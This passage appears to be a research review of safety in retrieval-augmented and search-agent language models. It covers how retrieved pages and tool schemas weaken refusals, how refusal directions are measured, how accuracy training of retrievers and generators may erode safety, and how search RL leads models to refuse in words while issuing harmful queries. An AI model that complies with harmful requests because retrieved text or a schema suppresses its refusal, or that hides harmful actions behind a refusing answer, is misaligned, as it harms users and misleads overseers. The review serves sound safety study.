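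When Nawal and colleagues swapped in pages on a different topic, average harm fell to 1.72, slightly below Control. These pages covered cash-machine malware, MDMA and a Linux security flaw, and some gave instructions. A guide to making a drug did not, on average, make the models more willing to help with an unrelated request. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the text matches the request, not on whether the text itself is dangerous.

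The off-topic result provides better evidence than the random articles in RAG-Safety-Bench against context length as the explanation, because the prompt restricted the models to the page less strictly. Most of the effect also remained when Nawal and colleagues replaced each on-topic page with a 400-word summary. Average harm across six models was then 0.58 above Control, compared with 0.92 for the full pages.

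They describe the combined effect of a relevant page with a simple sum:

ΔH = α + β · B + γ · s

Here ΔH is the rise in harm over Control, B is 1 if the model fetches the page for the harmful request and 0 otherwise, and s runs from 0 for a discouraging page to 1 for an enabling one. The reported averages give β ≈ 0.22, from Agent against DEFER, and γ ≈ 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. For a discouraging page in the Agent condition, s is 0 and the total rise is 0.45, which leaves about 0.23 for α, the effect of relevance alone. For an enabling page the rise is

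0.23 + 0.22 + 0.66 = 1.11

On these figures, the page's content is the largest factor, and relevance and commitment contribute about equally. This split is rough because the effects are not additive (the gap between Agent and DEFER fell to 0.12 with off-topic pages) and because pages with different stances also differ in length, source and vocabulary.

### Evidence that the harm comes from memory

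If a page that discourages an act leads to a harmful answer, the harmful content must come from somewhere other than the page. To find its source, Nawal and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on 100 requests each and found 26 and 28 cases, respectively, in which a discouraging page had made the response more harmful. GPT-4o scored the pages at about 2 for harm and the responses at over 4. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the responses did not appear on the page, though paraphrasing alone would produce many new sequences.

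A more direct test compared the responses with what each model writes with its refusals disabled and no page. In 21 of 25 cases, the response shared more vocabulary with this uncensored text than with the page. The models also gave more harmful responses to requests they could fulfil from memory. But this link remained clear only in the 14-billion-parameter model once Nawal and colleagues controlled for how harmful the responses were without a page.

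They then edited the pages and measured how likely each model was to begin its response with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" or "I". For the smaller model, the probability was 0.83 with no page and 0.18 with a discouraging page. When they replaced the page's topic words with neutral ones but kept its cautionary tone, the probability rose to 0.65. With an unrelated page of the same length, fetched in the same way, it was 0.77. The larger model showed a similar pattern.

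This is the closest evidence to a causal test of activated knowledge, but it has two weaknesses. The opening word is a crude sign of refusal, since a model may begin with "Based on the page" and decline a sentence later. It is also unclear how Nawal and colleagues chose the requests. They describe 50 cases per model in which the page had increased harm, but report only 26 and 28 such cases in the samples they drew from.

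The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. On requests that didn't involve copyright, discouraging pages raised harm by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. On copyright requests, the same pages lowered harm by more than 1.7 points in four of the six models, probably because a page about copyright enforcement rarely discusses the work the user wants. The effect of commitment was less consistent. Five of the six models were more harmful when they fetched the page for the harmful request, but DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when it had fetched the page beforehand. None of these models is current, so the size of either effect in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

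### A measurement inside the model

All of these tests infer the cause from what a model writes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, looked at its internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. The average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones gives a refusal direction r, the kind of direction that abliteration removes. The refusal score of a new prompt with activation h is

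s = h · r / ‖r‖

The score should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Pan and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the score separates the two. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests for agents with tools and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests with a plain chat prompt and 3% with a full agent prompt. To find the cause, they built up the agent prompt piece by piece and measured the AUROC at each step, always with the refusal direction from the chat prompt.

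| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompt | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Adding a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Adding instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Adding tool specifications (full agent prompt) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat prompt with harmless padding to the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full agent prompt, tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
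| Full agent prompt, tools described in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications caused the largest drop in every model, and padding of similar length had a much smaller effect. Developers usually write these specifications as a schema, a nested format that lists each tool's name, arguments and data types. The format seems to matter more than the meaning. Describing the same tools in plain text restored most of the separation, while replacing the words with nonsense and keeping the schema restored little or none (last two rows). Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

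They also changed Llama's activations directly, by subtracting the average difference between the schema and plain-text versions. At moderate strength, this raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. The experiment supports a causal role for the format, but the evidence would be stronger if they had also tried subtracting a random direction of the same size.

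Their fix, SafeKeep, first has the model judge a request with the tools described in plain text. If the request passes, the model carries it out with the usual schema. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%. With the schema kept during the check, the rate reached 45.0%, so almost half of the gain came from the extra check and the rest from the plain-text format. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, refusing 66.4% of requests when the check kept the schema and 57.4% when it used plain text.

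Refusal scores should be interpreted with some caution. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews research suggesting that *refusal* may not correspond to a single direction. Some of that research also separates refusing from recognising harm, and finds that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the harm.

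Pan and colleagues did not vary retrieved documents, so their result applies more to search agents than to ordinary RAG. It can't explain why models became less safe in An and colleagues' experiment, where the prompts contained no tools. A schema also doesn't always increase harm. The models in AgentREVEAL's off-topic test had a schema for their page-fetching tool and fetched a page before answering, yet their average harm was no higher than in Control. But that schema described only one simple tool, and a longer list of tools might have had more effect.

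The form of the documents may also matter. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that retrieve notes on earlier tasks, and found cases in which harmless notes led to unsafe behaviour because they were written as actions to carry out. An encyclopedia article is less likely to have this effect.

### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

An and colleagues found that harmless paragraphs made most models less safe. In RAG-Safety-Bench, on-topic articles left most models near their baseline. In AgentREVEAL, however, even pages that discourage the harmful act made seven of eight models more harmful.

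The last two studies conflict much less on the models they share, which are Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Harm rose clearly for Qwen in both studies. It did not rise reliably for Gemma or Llama in either when the documents were on-topic articles or discouraging pages. Four of the eight AgentREVEAL models are Qwen models, and discouraging pages raised their harm scores by about 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

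Some disagreement remains. AgentREVEAL also includes pages that discuss a topic but neither oppose the act nor provide what the user wants, and these are probably closer to the articles in RAG-Safety-Bench. With these pages, harm rose by about 0.4 for both Gemma and Llama. The Llama figure is less certain because 47% of its final outputs in the Agent condition were further tool calls rather than answers.

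The requests also differ, which may matter more than it seems. RAG-Safety-Bench consists of questions with answers in Wikipedia and leaves out requests to write harmful content. A model that must answer from its documents can truthfully reply that they don't contain a bomb recipe. That reply is less natural for some requests in the other two studies, such as writing a bomb threat or a misleading speech, because nobody expects the documents to contain the finished text.

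Differences in the prompts probably strengthen this effect. RAG-Safety-Bench tells the model to use only the documents, while AgentREVEAL asks it to act "based on the content". But wording alone can't explain why the results differ from those of An and colleagues, whose models were about equally unsafe under both kinds of instruction. An and colleagues also checked for harmful paragraphs less strictly, because their check needed two models to agree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded on-topic articles that gave even a partial answer. Some of the paragraphs that An and colleagues called harmless may therefore have helped the models answer.

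The studies also score harm differently, which adds to the confusion. If a response changes from a flat refusal to general information, its score on AgentREVEAL's scale rises from 1 to 2 and the average goes up, but a classifier that labels responses only as safe or unsafe may label both versions safe. AgentREVEAL's main results on stance also come from models that fetched the page for the harmful request, so they partly reflect the model's commitment to that request as well as the page's stance.

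Retrieved text can also make a model refuse more. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B refused more legitimate questions as the share of harmful documents in its prompt grew. Harmful text can apparently act as a warning when the question is innocent, even though relevant text makes some models more likely to comply with harmful questions.

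To decide between the explanations, a researcher would need to give the same models the same requests, including factual questions and writing tasks, and change one thing at a time. Some documents would be on-topic but contain no part of the answer, and others would be off-topic and equally long. The researcher would test each document with a strict instruction to use only the documents and with one that allows the model's own knowledge. The researcher would also supply the same text in three ways: pasted into a prompt without tools, fetched before the harmful request, and fetched because of it. Human raters would check a sample of the scores and record whether each refusal came from unwillingness or missing information.

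If length is the cause, on-topic and off-topic documents should increase harm equally. If activated knowledge is the cause, only on-topic documents should increase harm. They should do so even when pasted in, at least when the model is allowed to use what it knows. If commitment also contributes, harm should rise further when the model fetches the page because of the harmful request. Repeating the test with the tools described in plain text would show how much of that further rise comes from the schema.

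## Training retriever and generator to work together

Developers who train the parts of a RAG system mostly want more accurate answers, rather than a fix for weakened refusals. They usually complain that the retriever's top-scoring document is often not the one that helps the generator. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with the question "Who discovered penicillin?" A standard reranker might favour a long historical article because it is highly relevant to the topic, while the generator might do better with a short timeline entry.

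*Understand What LLM Needs* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 for this mismatch. The model answered questions from three datasets without documents, then again with documents the retriever had ranked 1st, 10th, 50th or 100th. Some documents ranked 100th still turned a wrong answer into a right one, and some near the top misled the model more than documents ranked far lower. This isn't very surprising, since the usual retriever maximises similarity between query and document, while the generator learns to predict text (*The Virtuous Cycle*, 2026).

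A developer can train the retriever to suit the generator, train the generator to cope with whatever documents arrive, or do both.

### Teaching the retriever which documents help

*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) trains the retriever while keeping the generator frozen. It uses only the probabilities the generator assigns to text, so it also works with some models available only through an API.

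Take a query x with a known correct answer y. The retriever fetches its top documents (20 during training), and a softmax turns their similarity scores into a probability distribution:

P_R(d | x) = exp( s(d, x) / γ ) / Σ exp( s(d′, x) / γ )

The generator then reads the query with one document at a time. The probability it gives to the correct answer each time produces a second distribution over the same documents:

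Q(d | x, y) = exp( p(y | d, x) / β ) / Σ exp( p(y | d′, x) / β )

Here s is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, and both sums run over the retrieved documents d′. The temperatures γ and β set how sharply each distribution favours its top document, and Shi and colleagues set both to 0.1. Training adjusts the retriever to reduce the KL divergence between the distributions, averaged over many queries:

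L = KL( P_R ‖ Q ) = Σ P_R(d | x) · log( P_R(d | x) / Q(d | x, y) )

Suppose the warehouse employee from the first section asks which cleaning products must not share a shelf, and the retriever finds three documents. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Document | Similarity s | P_R | Probability of the correct answer | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage policy that repeats the question's wording | 0.80 | 0.506 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
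| Table of incompatible chemicals | 0.75 | 0.307 | 0.40 | 0.844 |
| News report about a warehouse accident | 0.70 | 0.186 | 0.20 | 0.114 |

The retriever prefers the policy, but the generator is four times as likely to answer correctly with the table. The loss is

0.506 · log(0.506 / 0.042) + 0.307 · log(0.307 / 0.844) + 0.186 · log(0.186 / 0.114) ≈ 1.26 − 0.31 + 0.09 = 1.04

If training changes the similarities to 0.72, 0.85 and 0.73, the table of chemicals now ranks first. P_R becomes 0.173, 0.635 and 0.191, and the loss falls to 0.16.

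Shi and colleagues trained on 800,000 passages of 256 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, rather than on questions. They used the first half of each passage as x and the second half as the "correct answer" y. Taken literally, the formula for Q would be almost uniform for targets this long, because the probability of any particular 128-token text is practically zero whichever document comes with it. An implementation presumably needs a score that adjusts for length. Because training changes the retriever, the stored document vectors go out of date, so Shi and colleagues recomputed them every 3,000 steps.

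Most of the accuracy gain came from adding retrieved documents rather than from training the retriever. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3% by itself, 71.4% with the untrained retriever and 71.8% with the trained one. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, the scores were 40.6%, 44.7% and 45.5%. Training the retriever helped more with text prediction, where it raised the improvement from retrieval, averaged across eight models, from 4.7% to 7.7%.

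Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Relevance and Reasoning*, later applied several training signals to the same three rerankers. On Natural Questions, REPLUG's signal raised accuracy from 29.3% to 32.6% with one reranker but lowered it from 28.0% to 26.1% with another. Their own method has a language model explain why the known answer is correct, then trains the reranker to favour documents that resemble the explanation. It reached 35.1% and 35.7% with the same two rerankers. Jia and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution, but their result shows that the generator's probabilities can be a poor training signal.

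Recent methods tend to use the finished answer as the training signal instead. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) builds preference pairs of documents based on whether the generator answered correctly, and rebuilds them periodically as the reranker changes. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* trains the reranker with the quality of the generated answer as its reward.

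### Teaching the generator to use imperfect documents

Even a well-trained retriever sometimes returns the wrong page. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, therefore trained the generator as well. For each training example they retrieved several chunks of text and made one copy of the example per chunk. They then minimised

L = −Σ log p( y | c ⊕ x )

over all the copies, where c is the chunk, x the instruction and y the reference answer. The target is the same whether the chunk is useful or not. The generator thus learns to draw on a good chunk and to fall back on its own memory when the chunk is bad.

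In a separate step, Lin and colleagues trained the retriever's query encoder with a version of REPLUG's objective. Also training the document encoder made the results worse. With Llama 65B and no examples in the prompt, the average score on four benchmarks was 49.1, compared with 45.1 for the same model and retriever without this training. With five examples, the scores were closer, at 51.8 and 51.1. One or two further rounds, in which each trained component helped train the other, brought no further gain.

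In *PA-RAG*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to train the generator for three separate qualities, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning data, they selected up to five documents per question that together contained all the known short answers, and ChatGPT wrote a full response with citations. A second model checked whether the cited documents supported each claim. If they didn't, software searched the other combinations of documents for one that did. Wu and colleagues kept only complete responses with accurate citations, nearly 59,000 of them.

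They then ran DPO, the training on preference pairs described earlier, in three stages:

- **Informativeness.** The prompt contains only documents with answers. The preferred response is complete. To get the rejected one, Wu and colleagues hid some of the documents from the generator and kept a response that missed part of the answer.
- **Robustness.** The prompt also contains four noisy documents, of which two are on the topic and two are unrelated. The preferred response is the complete one written without the noise, and the rejected response is an incomplete one that the generator wrote with it.
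- **Citation quality.** The prompt includes a partly written response. The preferred continuation is a corrected citation, and the rejected one is the generator's original mistake.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy is the percentage of known short answers that appear in the response, and citation recall is the percentage of statements that their cited documents fully support. ASQA is a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

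| Training so far | ASQA accuracy | Natural Questions accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | ASQA citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 48.8 | 67.7 | 20.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 54.6 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| + informativeness | 44.0 | 60.1 | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| + robustness | 46.4 | 63.0 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| + citation quality | 46.2 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning + robustness only | 25.9 | 52.5 | 37.5 | – |

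Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in citations, while DPO produced most of the improvement in accuracy on ASQA and TriviaQA. The last row shows that accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 31 points when Wu and colleagues skipped training for informativeness and trained for robustness straight away. The same preference pairs therefore helped or did serious damage depending on what the model had learned before. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn to use documents before it can learn which ones to ignore.

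Wu and colleagues call informativeness "helpfulness", citation quality "honesty" and robustness to noise "harmlessness". A generator that is harmless in this sense ignores misleading documents when it answers a trivia question, but it has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Generators are also sensitive to the order of the documents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Stable-RAG*, 2026) gave models five documents, one of which contained the answer, and found that reordering them often changed a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened even when the document with the answer stayed first.

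Five documents can be ordered in 120 ways, and generating and checking an answer for every order takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead ran the model on each order only up to the point where it would begin its answer, and recorded its internal activations at that point. They grouped similar activations into clusters and generated one answer per cluster. On a sample of questions, the clusters matched the model's actual answers fairly well, with an F1 score of 84% for Llama-3-8B and 88% for Qwen3-8B.

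The answers determine what goes into the DPO training set:

| The model's answers across orders | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | (Question left out) | (Question left out) |
| Some correct, some wrong | Most frequent correct answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, answer not in the documents | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, answer in the documents | Correct answer | "I don't know" |

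This training raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy across three question sets and two retrievers from 45.7% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 50.3%. It beat ordinary DPO in five of six comparisons using Llama. Shuffling the documents lowered the trained Llama's accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

The trained model's answers still depend on the order of the documents. When the document with the answer came first, the rate at which reordering the others produced a wrong answer fell from 50.8% to 28.3%, but when it came last, the rate fell only from 84.4% to 73.0%. The trained model also answered "I don't know" to only 21.8% of the questions that neither the documents nor its own memory could answer, though without the training pairs that reward abstaining, it did so for just 0.5%.

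### Training both from the same preferences

Dong and colleagues' system, DPA-RAG, uses one set of observations about the generator to train both a reranker and the generator itself.

To collect these observations, they took the documents ranked 1st, 25th, 50th and 100th for each training question. The generator answered the question first without a document and then with each of the four. They labelled a document "aligned knowledge" if it changed a wrong answer to a right one, and "unaligned knowledge" if it changed a right answer to a wrong one. They discarded cases where the document made no difference, which left only about 20% of the training questions. To get more data, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each question in five ways, for example by adding constraints or splitting it into parts, and removed the rewrites that contradicted the original.

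The reranker learns from three losses at once. The pointwise loss trains it to classify a single document as aligned or unaligned. The pairwise loss trains it to put documents in the right order, according to the score

a · r(q, d) + (1 − a) · s(q, d)

where r is the generator's own rating of the document d for the question q, s is the retriever's similarity score and a sets the balance. The third loss is contrastive. It pulls the internal representation of a question towards those of its aligned documents and pushes it away from those of documents for other questions.

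The generator is trained in two steps. It first learns to state whether a labelled document, shown among random ones, is positive or negative for the question. It is then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on questions and answers, with documents that the new reranker has chosen. Training on both tasks at once gave worse and less stable results than training on them in sequence.

With Llama-2-7B, DPA-RAG raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 50.9% to 56.0% and on TriviaQA from 63.9% to 70.2%. The gains with GPT-4 were 2.4 and 4.4 points.

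Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell by 3.23 points without the new reranker, by 1.72 without the generator's first training step, and by 4.12 without either. Adding only the reranker to the stripped-down system therefore gains 4.12 − 1.72 = 2.40 points, and adding only the generator's step gains 4.12 − 3.23 = 0.89. Adding both gains 4.12, more than the two separate gains combined (3.29), so the components helped each other, at least modestly, when they learned from the same observations.

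### When a better retriever makes answers worse

Components trained separately may work less well together. For *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a system to answer questions about AI policy from 947 laws, standards and other documents. They trained the retriever, ColBERTv2, on passages people had marked as relevant or irrelevant, and the generator, Mistral-7B, with DPO on pairs of answers from which people had picked the better one. The system then answered 300 questions.

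| Retriever | Generator | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.581 |
| Original | Original | 0.605 |
| Trained | Original | 0.580 |
| Original | DPO-trained | 0.601 |
| Trained | DPO-trained | 0.559 |

Switching to the trained retriever lowered the DPO-trained generator's accuracy from 0.601 to 0.559. The fully trained system did worse than the generator with no documents, and the system with neither component trained did best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without access to the documents or web search.

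The differences are small for a test of this size. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about 0.04, or somewhat less because all the systems answered the same questions. A drop of 0.042 could therefore be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that training failed to help than that it did harm.

The trained retriever was also better only by some measures. It tended to rank the first relevant passage higher, and the share of all relevant passages that it ranked in its top five rose from 22% to 27–30%, depending on the training variant. But the generator receives the top 20 passages, and the share of all relevant passages among those fell from 59% to 48–51%. Part of this drop may come from the labelling, since Mathur and colleagues labelled only passages that the original retriever had found, which favours the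 original.

The generator's training probably didn't prepare it for bad retrieval either. Mathur and colleagues gave it the correct source document with every question when they generated the DPO data, so the data included no cases of missing or misleading passages. In use, such cases were common. For a question about the South Korean public sector's role in AI adoption, which the collection didn't cover, the retriever returned passages about the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator presented their contents as South Korean policy.

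Improving the retriever can make the whole system worse. A retriever that gets better at finding similar text also gets better at finding passages that resemble the query but don't answer it, which mislead a generator most. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that highly distracting passages lower the quality of answers even when a relevant document is also in the prompt. *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that search their past conversations, isolates the effect by keeping all the relevant conversations in the prompt and adding others. Answers got worse as more conversations were added, and similar conversations did more damage than unrelated ones.

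Sometimes a better retriever makes no difference to the answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Two changes sharply improved its retrieval but barely changed the quality of its answers, and on one of the two tests its small generator did best with no documents. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) finds that the benefit of retrieval depends strongly on the generator's capacity.

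### What accuracy training might do to refusals

None of these training methods includes harm in its objective, and none of the results includes rates of harmful responses or over-refusal on borderline requests.

| Method | What it trains | What the training rewards | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLUG | Retriever | Documents that make the reference text more likely | Text prediction, accuracy |
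| RA-DIT | Retriever and generator | The reference answer, whatever the chunk | Match with reference answers |
| PA-RAG | Generator | Complete answers with correct citations | Accuracy, citation quality |
| Stable-RAG | Generator | The same correct answer in every order | Accuracy, sensitivity to order, abstention |
| DPA-RAG | Reranker and generator | Documents that turn wrong answers into right ones | Accuracy |
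| AI-policy system | Retriever and generator | Relevant passages, answers that people prefer | Accuracy, relevance, faithfulness |

*Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, which uses DPO to train a model to choose between an answer from memory and an answer from documents. Its evaluation also measured only how well the model's answers matched the reference answers.

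The effect of this training on safety can therefore only be inferred. For the retriever, REPLUG's loss depends on y only through y's probability, so a harmful y would count the same as a harmless one. In the warehouse example, the table that training moved to the top also makes the harmful answer more likely for someone who wants to mix the products, and the trained retriever will probably rank that table highly for that person too.

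Some indirect evidence supports this. Accuracy training makes a retriever better at finding articles that contain the answer, and those articles were the most harmful kind in the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. However, better search queries did not make Yu and colleagues' agent less safe, which is some evidence against it. A retriever can also return only what the collection contains, so the risk is probably small for a library of tax forms, for example.

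The risk is more direct if harmful questions get into the training data. A safety-trained generator gives a harmful answer a low probability because it would normally refuse. A document can raise that probability by supplying the information or by weakening the refusal, and the loss rewards the retriever either way. DPA-RAG's labels have the same problem, because its procedure would count a refusal as a wrong answer and label a document that led the model to comply as "aligned knowledge". The public question sets in these experiments probably contain few harmful questions, but a company that trains on its own users' queries could include them without noticing.

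Training the generator carries a separate risk because it changes the weights that safety training adjusted. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models tuned on harmless answers written by people with models tuned on their own answers to the same questions. The models tuned on human answers became much more harmful, which suggests that unfamiliar content does more damage than tuning itself. If that holds for RAG, PA-RAG's first stage, which trains on ChatGPT's responses, may be riskier than training on Stable-RAG's pairs, many of which contain the model's own correct answers. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have compared the two.

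Accuracy training may also remove some accidental protection, such as refusals caused only by the documents lacking the answer. RA-DIT trains a generator to answer from memory in that case. Stable-RAG rewards "I don't know" when the documents lack the answer, and penalises it when they contain the answer and the model keeps getting it wrong. All of these generator methods aim to fix the poor use of documents that made Gemma-7B look safe in the experiment by An and colleagues. A model like Gemma could therefore give more harmful answers after training even if its tendency to comply with harmful requests stayed the same.

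Developers could add safety to this kind of training by including harmful questions paired with documents and marking refusals as the preferred response. PA-RAG's results suggest that timing would matter. A refusal stage that came too early could plausibly do the same kind of damage as premature robustness training, or lose its effect when later stages reward complete answers.

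## Training search agents to be safe as well as useful

Researchers have found that training search agents for accuracy often makes them more harmful. At least in small models, developers can avoid much of this increase in harm by also rewarding safe behaviour in the same training run, with little loss of accuracy.

### How a reward for correct answers teaches a model to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a search agent without examples of good searches, using only questions, reference answers and a search engine. The model reasons in writing about the question. If it lacks information, it writes a query between two markers, and software runs the search and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues, and may search again, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The record of reasoning, queries, results and answer is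 called a trajectory.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It doesn't score the queries, so training makes a query more likely only because its trajectory ended in a matching answer.

One algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt gets an advantage:

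A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose an agent tries the warehouse question about cleaning products four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token that the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including its queries. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, instead estimates the advantage with a second network that learns to predict rewards.

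Apart from a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, both algorithms maximise

J = E[ (1 / Σ I_t) · Σ I_t · min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ]

The sums run over the tokens t of a trajectory. The ratio ρ_t is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and the clipping discourages large changes in a single update. The mask I_t is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. Without the mask, the updates would also train the model on the text of the search results, which it didn't write. The model still reads the results, so they can influence its answer.

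Jin and colleagues report that this training beat ordinary RAG methods by a relative 41% with Qwen2.5-7B and 20% with Qwen2.5-3B. But the reward doesn't encourage restraint. The model can often earn it most reliably by searching for exactly what the question asks and continuing until it finds the answer. Safety training is supposed to prevent this behavior when the request is harmful.

### How much safety the training costs

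Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used this method to train Llama-3.2-3B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models searched either Wikipedia or the live web. A judge model then scored their responses to harmful requests from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

With an ordinary prompt, the trained models refused about as often as the originals. Qwen-7B's refusal score was 91.8 before training and 92.5 after. It often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering.

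However, the trained Llama model wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, and the trained Qwen-14B scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its queries. An evaluator who reads only the final answers would miss these queries.

The refusals were also fragile. When Yang and colleagues made the trained models search before they could begin to refuse, the models wrote a series of increasingly specific harmful queries and gave less safe answers.

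The paper's abstract reports that the safety of Qwen's queries fell by up to 68.6% relative to the original model. But that figure matches the drop in the trained model's own score, from 72.3 without the early search to 22.7 with it. The original Qwen also scored only about 37 when it had to search early, so the training can account for only part of the fall. Yang and colleagues did find that the trained models scored below the originals across model sizes, and that GRPO reduced safety more than PPO.

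*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a second measurement, counting harmful responses without forcing an early search. On 919 requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), Qwen-2.5-7B responded harmfully to 16.2% without search, 29.1% as an untrained search agent, and 32.4% after accuracy training with PPO. Most of the increase came from access to search. Training mattered more for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, raising its rate from 39.8% to 51.4%.

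With GRPO, however, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent was safer than the untrained one, at 23.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that GRPO harms safety more, although the two papers measure different things under different prompts. Training for accuracy seems to reduce safety often but not always, and the size of the loss depends on the model, the algorithm and the test.

### A penalty on the model's internal state

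Yang and colleagues studied what changes inside a model by comparing its activations at the marker that opens a search query. They found a direction between harmless and harmful searches by subtracting average activations, the same method used to find a refusal direction. Shifting the original Qwen's activations along this direction raised the safety score of its queries from 36.1 to 64.5, so the direction influences what the model searches for. It was nearly at right angles to Qwen's refusal direction, which may explain how a model can refuse in words and still write a harmful query. Over 200 steps of search training, activations moved towards the harmful end, reaching about 2.5 times the original model's value.

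Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r = r_task − λ · p, where p = max(0, ĥ · d̂)

Here r_task is the usual reward for a correct answer, and h is the activation at the opening marker, computed with a frozen copy of the original model. The hats mean that both vectors have length 1, so p is the cosine of the angle between them, cut off at zero. The constant λ was 16 in the main results.

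All the training questions can be harmless. About 10% of Qwen's queries on such questions still fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average p of roughly 0.04. A correct answer after a query like that earns

1 − 16 · 0.04 = 0.36

instead of 1. Because h comes before the first word of the query, the model can avoid the penalty only by changing the reasoning that leads up to the search.

The penalty added 0.3% to the computing cost and barely affected accuracy. The table shows safety scores when the models had to search early.

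| Model | Measure | Original model | Search-trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Safety of answers | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Safety of queries | 37.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusal | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety of answers | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety of queries | 22.5 | 24.8 |

The penalty returns the trained models to roughly their original score. The choice of direction matters, since penalizing a random one had no effect. The score is still poor, at 39.7 out of 100, because the original models were already weak when they had to search early. Yang and colleagues tested the penalty only against the kind of prompt that had revealed the problem, not against an attacker who knows about the penalty.

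### SafeSearch's two rewards

Developers can make an agent safer than the model it started from by including harmful requests in its training. The simplest method is to train the model to refuse these requests in plain text, but *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that this only partly prevents searches for harmful requests. When seven open models fetched a page for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Training on plain-text refusals made such fetches rarer in the three cases where the model still used the tool normally for harmless requests, but did not eliminate them.

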